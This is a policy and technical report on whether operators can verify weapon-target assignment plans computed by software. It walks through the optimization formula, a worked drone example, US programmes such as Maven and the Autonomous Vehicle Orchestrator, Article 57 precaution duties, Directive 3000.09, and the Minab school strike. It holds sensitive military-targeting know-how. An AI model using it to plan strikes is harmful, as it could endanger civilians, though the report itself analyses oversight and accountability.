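# Whether operators can verify combinatorial target-assignment plans they did not compute

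## The assignment problem and the person who approves the plan

The weapon-target assignment problem is a standard problem in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with the use of limited resources. One side has a stock of weapons and a list of targets that differ in value, and each weapon has its own chance of destroying each target. The task is to match weapons to targets so that as little of the targets' total value as possible survives. Researchers took up the problem in the 1950s, and the same mathematics applies to an attacker who sends drones against tanks and a defender who fires interceptors at incoming missiles.

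Software can now match hundreds of weapons to targets in seconds, and a person then has to approve the plan. That person did not compute the plan and could not have done so for more than a handful of weapons. This report covers how much of the plan they can still verify: which errors a person can find unaided, which require a machine to find, and which both are likely to miss.

An *assignment plan* is a list of which weapon or vehicle goes to which target. A *pairing* is one line of that list, a single weapon with a single target. The *solver* is the program that computes the plan from a *model*, a description of the situation. The model includes the targets, their values, the probabilities of success, the constraints and the *objective*, which is the quantity to be minimized or maximized. A plan is *feasible* if it obeys every constraint in the model. The *reviewer* is the operator or commander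 who approves, changes or rejects the plan.

### The formula

For $M$ weapons and $N$ targets, Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, set out the basic problem. With $s_j$ for the chance that target $j$ survives, it is:

$$\min \sum_{j=1}^{N} V_j s_j \quad \text{with} \quad s_j = \prod_{i=1}^{M} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{N} x_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every weapon } i$$

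Here $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that weapon $i$ destroys target $j$, so $1-p_{ij}$ is the probability that it fails to destroy it. The variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if weapon $i$ is assigned to target $j$ and 0 otherwise. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so weapons assigned to other targets do not change the product.

The formula multiplies each target's value by the miss probabilities of all the weapons assigned to it, then adds the results for all targets. The total is the plan's *surviving value*, the target value expected to remain after the strike, so lower is better for the attacker. The constraint on the right means that each weapon goes to exactly one target.

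"Expect" has its statistical sense here. A target worth 10 that faces one drone with even odds contributes 5 to the sum, although in any actual strike the target ends up either destroyed or standing. A second drone with even odds brings the 5 down to 2.5. The two drones are identical, yet the first takes away 5 points and the second only half as much, because the second matters only if the first misses. (The multiplication also assumes that the misses are independent. One jammer that stops both drones would spoil the sum.)

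The worth of pairing a weapon with a target is not fixed, because it depends on where all the other weapons go. The problem is much easier without that dependence. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) lists earlier exact methods for two special cases. In one, all the weapons are identical, so only the number going to each target matters. In the other, no target may receive more than one weapon, so every pairing has a fixed worth.

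Ahuja and colleagues' version differs slightly from the formula above because it groups weapons by type and lets some stay unused. In the basic problem, this option doesn't change the best achievable result, because using one more weapon can never raise the surviving value. It matters once a commander wants to save weapons for later. They also list constraints that practical versions add, such as a minimum or maximum number of weapons on a target, or a bound on a single target's survival value.

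### Four drones, three targets

The rest of this report uses a small example in which four drones, A to D, face three targets, T1 to T3, with values of 10, 8 and 5. The table gives each drone's probability of destroying each target.

| Drone | T1 (value 10) | T2 (value 8) | T3 (value 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | out of reach |

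With three possible targets for each of four drones, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 plans on paper. Drone D cannot reach T3, which leaves 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54. Two of them are:

- **Plan 1:** A to T1, C and D to T2, B to T3.
- **Plan 2:** B and D to T1, A to T2, C to T3.

Readers may want to choose a plan before reading the arithmetic. Plan 1 looks good at first. It sends the strongest drone to the most valuable target, at the highest probability in the table, and sends two drones to the second most valuable target. Plan 2 looks a little odd by comparison. It takes A away from T1, where A is most effective, and uses two weaker drones for a job A could have done alone.

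| Target | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| T2 | 8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 |
| T3 | 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 |
| Surviving value | 7.4 | 4.8 |

Plan 2 leaves about a third less target value than Plan 1. It leaves 0.2 more at T1, but 0.8 less at T2 and 2.0 less at T3. Plan 1's weakness is its use of drone B. B would succeed four times in five against T1, but Plan 1 already assigns A there and sends B to T3, where it succeeds one time in five. Sending B to T1 as well would hardly help. B removes 8 points of value on average when it attacks T1 alone, but only 0.8 when it follows A, because A has usually succeeded already.

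A sensible person who works down the target list in order of value would also arrive at Plan 1. T1 comes first and gets A, the best drone for it. T2 gets C, the best of the remaining drones. T3 is left with B, since D cannot get there. D then goes to T2, where it adds 1.6 points, rather than to T1, where it would add 0.4. Each step is the best available at the time, but the resulting plan still scores well below Plan 2. A reviewer who checks each pairing separately, asking whether this is a good drone for this target, would probably approve Plan 1 and query Plan 2.

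### Why the best plan is hard to find

A patient person could do the sums above by hand for all 54 plans in an afternoon. But with 10 targets and 20 drones, each drone has 10 possible destinations, so there are 10^20 plans. A computer that scored a billion plans a second would take about 3,000 years to score them all, and each additional drone would multiply that time by ten.

A problem with a large number of possibilities can still be easy, since a clever method may skip nearly all of them. But Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986, as Ahuja and colleagues report, that the assignment problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether any plan leaves a surviving value of, say, 5 or less, and the evidence for "yes" is such a plan. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class,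 because a method that solved one of them quickly in every case would solve every problem in NP quickly. Nobody has found such a method. A reviewer can quickly check a plan against written rules, because a program can go through the list of pairings and add up the results. Showing that no better plan exists is hard because the claim covers every other plan, and in general there is no short list to check unless the solver supplies a certificate, which is extra data that lets a simpler program confirm its answer.

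NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and solvers do much better in practice. When Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003, no existing exact method could solve cases with even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Theirs solved cases of up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, and came close to the best plan for 200 weapons and 200 targets within a few seconds. Pytlak and colleagues say solvers can now handle more than 10,000 weapons and targets. That figure is for the static version of the problem, used in the formula and the running example, where all the targets are known at the start and all the weapons are fired at once.

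In the dynamic version, new targets appear at random, and later shots depend on the results of earlier ones. Pytlak and colleagues handle this by re-solving the problem over a moving time window. A reviewer of such a system would face a stream of revised plans, each of which might rearrange pairings they had already looked at.

Not every solver aims for the best plan. Pytlak and colleagues note that the most common methods in the literature are heuristics, search procedures that tend to find good plans but offer no proof of how good they are. Ahuja and colleagues complained in 2003 that, without exact methods, nobody could estimate the quality of the plans that the heuristics of the day produced. A reviewer may have no way to tell whether the plan on the screen is the best one, nearly the best one, or just the one the search had reached when it stopped.

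The solver also depends on estimates made before it runs. Pytlak and colleagues describe assignment in air defence as the third of four steps in a repeating cycle. Before assignment, other software estimates how dangerous each incoming object is and which ones to engage first. After the shots, the final step assesses the results and the cycle starts again. The solver receives the earlier estimates as plain numbers, like the 10, 8 and 5 in the example, and cannot check them.

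### Who reviews the plans, and on what

The most prominent current American project is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one operator direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley, opened it with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group on 13 January 2026, as a prize challenge worth up to 100 million dollars. In its launch statement, DIU (2026) called for technology that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions that machines can execute.

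On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, the current name of the Defense Department, announced that the programme had moved forward. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the announcement, in which Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser claims that the Orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". Strasiser is chief operating officer of the department's new office for unmanned systems. The memorandum behind that office, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, makes it the single integrator for all of the department's unmanned and autonomous programmes. The department will release results on how well the competing systems perform only when the challenge is over.

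The reviewer in this case would not be a specialist. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the aim is for an ordinary servicemember without special training to give broad orders to a whole formation. One sample command in the guidance to companies is to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software has to turn such orders into a detailed plan for several vehicles, possibly of different types.

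DIU's launch statement does not specify an algorithm, so it is unclear whether the Orchestrator solves the formula above. But any software that divides several armed vehicles among several targets faces some version of the problem. An operator who speaks an order in plain English does not set any values or probabilities, so a word like "priority" has to be converted into a number, such as 10, 8 or 5, before it reaches the solver.

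Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said in the launch statement that the human must have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". An operator can see what the system is doing by reading the plan's list of assignments, but understanding why is harder. Plan 2, for example, sends drone A to T2 even though it is better against T1, because the arrangement as a whole leaves less value standing than the alternatives do. A person cannot check that claim by hand once the numbers of drones and targets grow.

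The plan may also change after approval, because the Orchestrator has to adapt it to new information without waiting for permission. According to the guidance that Breaking Defense quotes, jamming or terrain can be expected to cut the link at times, so the display must be realistic about communications and autonomy, "preventing false assumptions of control". A reviewer who approves a plan shortly before the link drops has in effect also approved whatever changes the software makes afterwards.

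Swarm Forge, a Pentagon experiment on 8 January 2026, shows the same division of labour on a very small scale. One lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. With one attacker per tank, there are only six ways to pair them, so nobody needed a proof that the pairing was good. Accounts of who did what do not quite agree. The narrator of the official video said that the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, whose software ran the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

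Palantir's Maven Smart System has the longest record in operations. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the Pentagon's public demonstrations to describe what a user sees. Computer vision marks possible targets in live video with a yellow box. The user selects one, compares nearby strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* adds that a component called AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapon for each target, taking into account ordnance, flying time, weapons loading and where friendly forces are. The same article puts Maven's output at up to 1,000 target nominations an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

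Maven played a similar role in the 2026 war on Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a Palantir conference on 12 March that US forces used it to find the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target and to generate courses of action, including the munitions to use (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

These descriptions all present the choice one target at a time, which matters for verification. Time to strike, distance and fuel are useful for comparing assets against one target, but none of them shows how the choice affects the other targets. On such a screen, drone A would rank first for T1 on probability of success, and the information about T1 would not show that A is more useful against another target. Plan 1 came from choosing in this way.

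Sometimes the reviewer does not choose the weapon. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, an article for the defence publisher Janes that draws on conversations with the company, reports that parts of Palantir's software can run automatically to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved the target on a phone or tablet, and the system made the pairing.

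A user's view also depends on their role. *Target Workbench*, a Palantir product description, describes a board where targets move through columns such as "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval", and each user sees only the stages their permissions cover. There are good security reasons for this, but a reviewer at the approval stage may be unable to see the work that put a target on the board.

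Speed makes verification harder. In a series of US Air Force trials called DASH, software from several vendors has competed with human teams at battle management. In the second trial, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds, and two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to read one vendor's output. The machines were about as accurate as the human teams. In one case only 70 percent of recommendations were valid, so a reviewer would have had to catch three bad ones in every ten, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90 percent.

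The machines did much better in the third trial. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that they generated full courses of action in under a minute, and that the best system's output was 97 percent viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent for humans, who took around 19 minutes. These results make a decent case for letting software do the planning, but they measure whether a plan would work, not whether it is the best one or close to it. Plan 1 would presumably count as viable because every drone can reach its target and no rule in the example forbids any of the pairings, yet it leaves 7.4 when 4.8 was possible.

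A reviewer who wants to check more than viability can start with the targets, their values and the probabilities, because every later check depends on these inputs. A proof that no plan beats Plan 2 is of little use if T1 is a decoy. The reviewer can then check feasibility, meaning whether the force can carry out the plan and whether the plan breaks any rule. The next check is whether the important targets get enough weapons, since a good total can hide a shortfall, and the last is whether a better plan exists. How much of this checking a reviewer is obliged to do depends on what approval means in law and in military practice.

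## What the approver is asked to vouch for

A reviewer who approves an assignment plan could be vouching that every target is lawful, that the strikes will not harm too many civilians, that the plan is sensible, or that no better plan exists. The last claim is by far the hardest to check, so it matters whether anyone has to vouch for it. The law of armed conflict does not oblige a commander to find the most destructive plan, but some of its rules call for a comparison with plans that the reviewer never sees.

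### The duties in Article 57

The main text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It lists the precautions an attacker must take to protect civilians and assigns the most important ones to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A reviewer who can reject a plan decides upon an attack in any ordinary sense of the words, even if software computed the plan. The staff who set the solver's values and constraints presumably count as planners.

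The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It accepts many of the same duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) matches Article 57 to rules 15 to 21 in its list of customary rules. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) divides the article into seven components, beginning with a general duty of constant care to spare civilians. The other six are more specific and differ in how much of the plan a reviewer has to look at.

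**Verifying the target.** The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that each target is a military objective. Whether a target qualifies doesn't depend on which drone is assigned to it, so a reviewer can check the targets one at a time and ignore the solver's calculations.

**Choosing means and methods.** The attacker must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm. Whether one pairing meets this requirement depends on the rest of the plan. Suppose families live beside T1, nobody lives near the other targets, and drone B carries a much larger warhead than the other three drones. Plan 2 sends B and D to T1. Of the 54 possible plans, the best one that keeps B away from T1 sends A to T1, B and D to T2, and C to T3. It leaves a surviving value of 1.0 + 3.36 + 2.0 = 6.36, compared with 4.8 for Plan 2.

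Sparing the families the larger warhead would therefore make the plan worse by 1.56 points of surviving value. Whether to accept that is a human judgment, but nobody can make it without knowing that the option exists. A reviewer who sees only Plan 2 will not find the option by studying drone B's line more closely, because it requires three of the four drones to change targets.

The rule of proportionality forbids launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Here too, reading one line of the plan in isolation can mislead the approver. Drone D would remove 4 points at T1 on its own. In Plan 2, where B also attacks T1, D removes only 0.8, a fifth of that, but the danger from its warhead is no smaller.

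The solver's points are somebody's estimate of military advantage in the legal sense, not the advantage itself. Several NATO members declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. On that reading, the reviewer should weigh B and D together, and perhaps the entire plan. Queguiner, writing for the ICRC, adds that the principle of proportionality covers more than the duty to take precautions.

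When an attacker can choose among several military objectives that offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to select the one whose attack endangers civilians least. For example, if attacking either a bridge in town or one outside it would offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one outside town.

A solver can make this choice without anyone noticing. Suppose there are more targets than drones, and two targets have the same value and the same chances of success. If the objective function counts only the value of surviving targets, the two are tied, and the program may settle the tie by their order in the list. Article 57(3) requires such a tie to be settled by which attack is expected to endanger civilians less. The choice may also have been made earlier, when somebody put one bridge on the target list and left another off, in which case studying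 the plan won't reveal it. American lawyers have denied that Article 57(3) is customary law, so whether it binds an American reviewer is disputed.

The attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel continues after approval, but it is hard to perform once jamming has cut the link to the drones.

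| Duty | What the reviewer has to look at |
|---|---|
| Verify the target | One target at a time |
| Choose means and methods | The pairing, and which other weapons the plan could free |
| Proportionality | All weapons on the target, possibly the whole plan |
| Choose the least dangerous target | Other targets, including some that are not in the model |
| Warn, cancel or suspend | One attack at a time, before and after approval |

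None of these duties requires the commander to minimize surviving value. A commander who approves Plan 1 wastes drones and leaves more of the enemy intact, which is a military failing, but Article 57 does not forbid it. A better plan matters legally when it would endanger fewer civilians, and the solver's objective may not account for civilians.

### "Feasible" in law and in the solver

Under Article 57, the duties to verify targets and choose means and methods extend only to what is "feasible". In optimization, a plan is feasible if it breaks no constraint in the model, as is true of all 54 plans in the example. In law, a precaution is feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. That definition comes from a 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, and several states have adopted it for Article 57.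 A plan can therefore be feasible for the solver but unlawful because the attacker omitted a practicable precaution. Using "practicable" for the legal sense helps avoid confusing the two.

What is practicable depends on the time and tools available. A reviewer with ten seconds can do less than one with an hour, and the law allows for that. Human staff might have needed an afternoon to rework the plan so that B stayed away from T1, but a solver can do it almost at once if someone thinks to ask. It is then hard to argue that asking was impracticable. Fast solvers could therefore increase what the law expects of the people who use them, though this is an inference from the definition and not settled law.

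The standard also varies with the setting. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber operations, explains that Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable" rather than "all feasible" precautions in operations at sea or in the air, while attacks from the sea or air on targets on land fall under the ordinary rules. An operator directing a mixed fleet could have to meet both standards in a single plan.

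### What American policy requires

The main American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Its central sentence requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate". A separate paragraph requires the people who authorize or operate the weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

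The approval a system needs under the directive depends mostly on who selects the targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and it does not need these approvals. Its software may still rank the selected targets and control when to fire.

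A solver that divides drones among targets chosen by an operator would therefore probably count as part of a semi-autonomous system, although the directive does not mention assignment by name. The operator need not choose each target individually, but can select a specific target group, which could be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Software could then decide which tanks in the formation get two drones and which get none. If it later added a tank from outside the formation without the operator's approval, it would be selecting targets itself, and the system would fall into the stricter category.

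Other provisions of the directive bear more directly on verification. They call for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and for an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators". The military departments must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities. This requirement is in tension with the Orchestrator's aim of serving people without special training. An interface can also meet the "readily understandable" standard by showing clearly what the system will do, without showing what it might have done instead.

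According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July. On 16 September, 13 days after the deadline, Oliverio (2026) still cited the 2023 version in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. No amended directive seems to have been made public, so the 2023 wording is the one to use.

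Congress may turn that wording into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The department can satisfy the directive's design rule by building a system that allows judgment, but the Senate text would require it to make sure people exercise that judgment. The draft keeps the undefined word "appropriate".

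Allies word their policies differently. According to The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, Australia's coalition partners use three policy formulations, all based on the same body of law. Reviewers in a multinational headquarters could therefore be checking the same plan under different policies.

### The talks in Geneva

There is no international treaty yet to settle what human control requires. Talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. In August 2026 the ICRC judged that draft elements from the convention's expert group were a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the draft's combination of prohibitions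 and regulations and its emphasis on the human role.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

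Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft changed on the last night. Around two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both governments, but the published outcome is consistent with this account.

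Even a strong treaty might not have settled how much a reviewer must understand before approving a plan. It would have covered weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and an assignment plan that a person must click to approve involves human intervention by definition. The level of understanding required still depends on Article 57 and national policy, and it remains open to argument.

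### Three views of approval

The most permissive view is that approval requires only lawful targets and sensible pairings, not proof of optimality. Nobody seems to have defended this view in quite those words for assignment software, but Schmitt and Schauss (2019) provide much of the basis for it in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*. They argue that the law does not set one fixed threshold of certainty for attacking, because a single threshold would neither reflect how targeting works in practice nor capture the balance the law is meant to achieve.

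If the law has no fixed threshold even for whether a target is military, it would be strange to require mathematical certainty that no better plan exists. Commanders have never had that certainty, since a human staff usually offers a few courses of action and the commander picks one without knowing what the staff failed to think of. Requiring proof would also rule out human plans, which were viable less than half the time in the Air Force's third trial. The required care can also vary with the stakes. Sending a drone against a lone radar in the desert calls for less inquiry into alternatives than sending one to T1 with families next door.

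The weakness of this view is its test of whether each pairing is "sensible". In the example with the larger warhead, every pairing in Plan 2 can look lawful and sensible on its own without the reviewer learning that a plan with less danger to civilians was available. A standard that covers only individual pairings will miss any problem in how they combine, as it would with Plan 1.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, told Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Oliverio. She was testifying at the hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge an AI recommendation, and that AI had cut decisions in Ukraine from hours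 to minutes.

The argument is strong because it is about what approval changes. If a reviewer would approve a plan whether it was good or bad, their approval doesn't stop bad plans, but it does let others blame them for one. Even a conscientious reviewer of Plan 2 is in this position if they have only a few seconds, a list of four pairings, and no way to request another plan.

Members of the House of Representatives have proposed a bill that would partly remedy this by making commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). That would give a reviewer independent information about T1, but not about whether drone B should be sent there. For lethal force in general, the bill accepts "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and a hurried click could arguably count as approval.

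Mysyshyn's conditions are hard to apply. A person could not check 10^20 plans even with more time, so "enough information" has to mean information a person can use, such as a few alternative plans or a certificate from the solver. Careful review can also lead to deaths if it makes an interceptor arrive too late. Directive 3000.09 exempts some defensive systems from its senior review, including operator-supervised systems that engage materiel targets to protect crewed ships or bases from saturation attacks.

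A third school would rely mainly on testing the solver and approving the limits within which it may work. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, comes closest to this view. It argues that human operators cannot process the data or keep up with the pace that future unmanned forces will demand, and it calls for systematic evaluation of the AI so that a force knows how it behaves and where it fails. It would also extend the definition of an autonomous weapon system to software that selects targets and directs weapons. That could bring some orchestration software under the directive's senior review, which already covers whether a system stays within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. Bondar and Mande do not say that responsibility should pass from the reviewer to the testers, but their premises suggest it.

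Many software errors are patterns that show up over many cases. If a solver neglects low-value targets in three plans out of every hundred, someone reading one plan cannot detect the pattern, but a tester with thousands of plans can find it and have it fixed before combat. In the Air Force's second DASH trial, a single change to one algorithm raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to above 90. Reviewers could not have made that improvement by rejecting plans one at a time.

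Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) objects that current tests of AI models reveal little about military use, where people work under time pressure and in a hierarchy, and that they do not adequately measure over-reliance on the machine or operators' gradual loss of skill. The objection applies most strongly to tests of language models in isolation, and a programme that tested solver and reviewer together could answer much of it. A more basic difficulty is that Article 57 requires verification of the actual target, and a test report can show that a solver handles decoys well on average but cannot show that T1 is not a decoy today.

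### Where they part

Under all three views, the reviewer does not have to solve the assignment problem again, and an attack on a target that nobody tried to verify cannot be excused. The views differ on what to conclude when the reviewer has too little time.

If a reviewer approves Plan 2 in ten seconds, with the families beside T1 and the larger warhead on drone B, the approval may well be lawful on the reading built from Schmitt and Schauss, provided that the target was properly confirmed, the expected harm was not excessive and nothing more was practicable in that time. On Mysyshyn's argument, someone chose to allow only ten seconds, so the shortage of time is a defect in the system and the commander who set the pace cannot use it as an excuse. Bondar and Mande's position raises the question of whether anyone should have left this to the reviewer at all. A constraint that kept large warheads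 away from housing would have ruled out Plan 2 before the reviewer saw it, and testers could have checked in advance that the solver enforced that constraint.

This disagreement is partly about responsibility, which no experiment can settle, and partly empirical. If reviewers with more time and better information catch most bad plans, Mysyshyn's conditions are worth the delay. If they still miss most of them, the case for relying on constraints and testing becomes much stronger. Experiments on how people handle machine advice can help decide which is true. The ten-second reviewer would probably do best to check T1 itself, since the duty to verify a target applies under all three views and no earlier test can show what is there now.

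## Checking the inputs: targets, values and probabilities

Suppose T1 is a decoy, a plywood launcher with a heater inside. The model still lists it as a target worth 10, so Plan 2 sends B and D there and the screen shows a surviving value of 4.8. The solver's calculation is correct, but half the force is attacking a decoy. With T1 off the list, the best plan would send A and D to T2 and B and C to T3. That would leave 2.56 of the 13 points of real target value, whereas Plan 2 leaves 3.6.

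Nothing on the face of the plan reveals this. The four pairings and the total look the same whether T1 is a launcher or a sheet of plywood, and a second run of the solver would return them again. To find the error, someone has to compare the inputs with evidence from outside the model. Who can do that, and how quickly, depends on the input. (Rules missing from the model's constraints are a separate problem, which belongs to the check on feasibility.)

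### What the target is

A target enters the model as a database record with a location, a description and evidence. An imagery analyst can check the record by comparing a recent satellite picture with the older one it was based on. That probably takes minutes for a simple site and hours for a complicated one, or longer if nobody has a recent picture. A reviewer with ten seconds can still read the date of the newest evidence, if the display shows it. How quickly evidence goes out of date depends on the target, since a building may keep the same use for decades while a launcher on a truck can leave in minutes.

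The most serious recent case of an alleged input failure is the missile strike that destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Early reports, such as Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, gave at least 175 dead.

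The site had been military. According to Air Force Times, the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images placed it inside the installation's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. Anyone with a browser could have learned that it was a school, because it had a website and had been online for years, according to the Reuters investigation *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, published in The Business Standard.

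Press reports describe how these changes were left out of the target record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times account in which an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The imagery was seven years old, according to the New York Times. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

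If this account is right, the number of reviews made little difference, because a second reviewer who reads the same outdated record adds almost nothing to the first. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly argues that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military without comparing current and older satellite photos. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. American doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it.

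AI's role in the strike is disputed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed, along with old intelligence and imagery. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

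These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Software that recommends a site because the official record lists it as a naval facility may be working as designed. That would support Palantir's denial in a narrow sense, but it would leave open whether the software should have displayed the age of the evidence or compared the record with a public map. The published accounts concern the target record and contain no claim that weapons were badly matched with targets.

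Outdated records have long been a problem in American targeting, with or without AI. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting who called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) discusses Minab alongside two mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians.

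The Pentagon had not published its findings on the strike as of 26 November, according to O'Connor, so the explanations above rest on what officials and other sources told the press. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, but President Trump blamed Iran two days later. A further investigation began that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A UN mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

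Some critics blame the pace, but haste on the day can't be the whole explanation, because the school was a fixed site whose record had been wrong for years. With Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. If comparing old and new images took half an hour per target, checking the first day's list would have taken 500 hours, or 21 analysts working around the clock. A large military that can prepare its lists in advance could do that much work.

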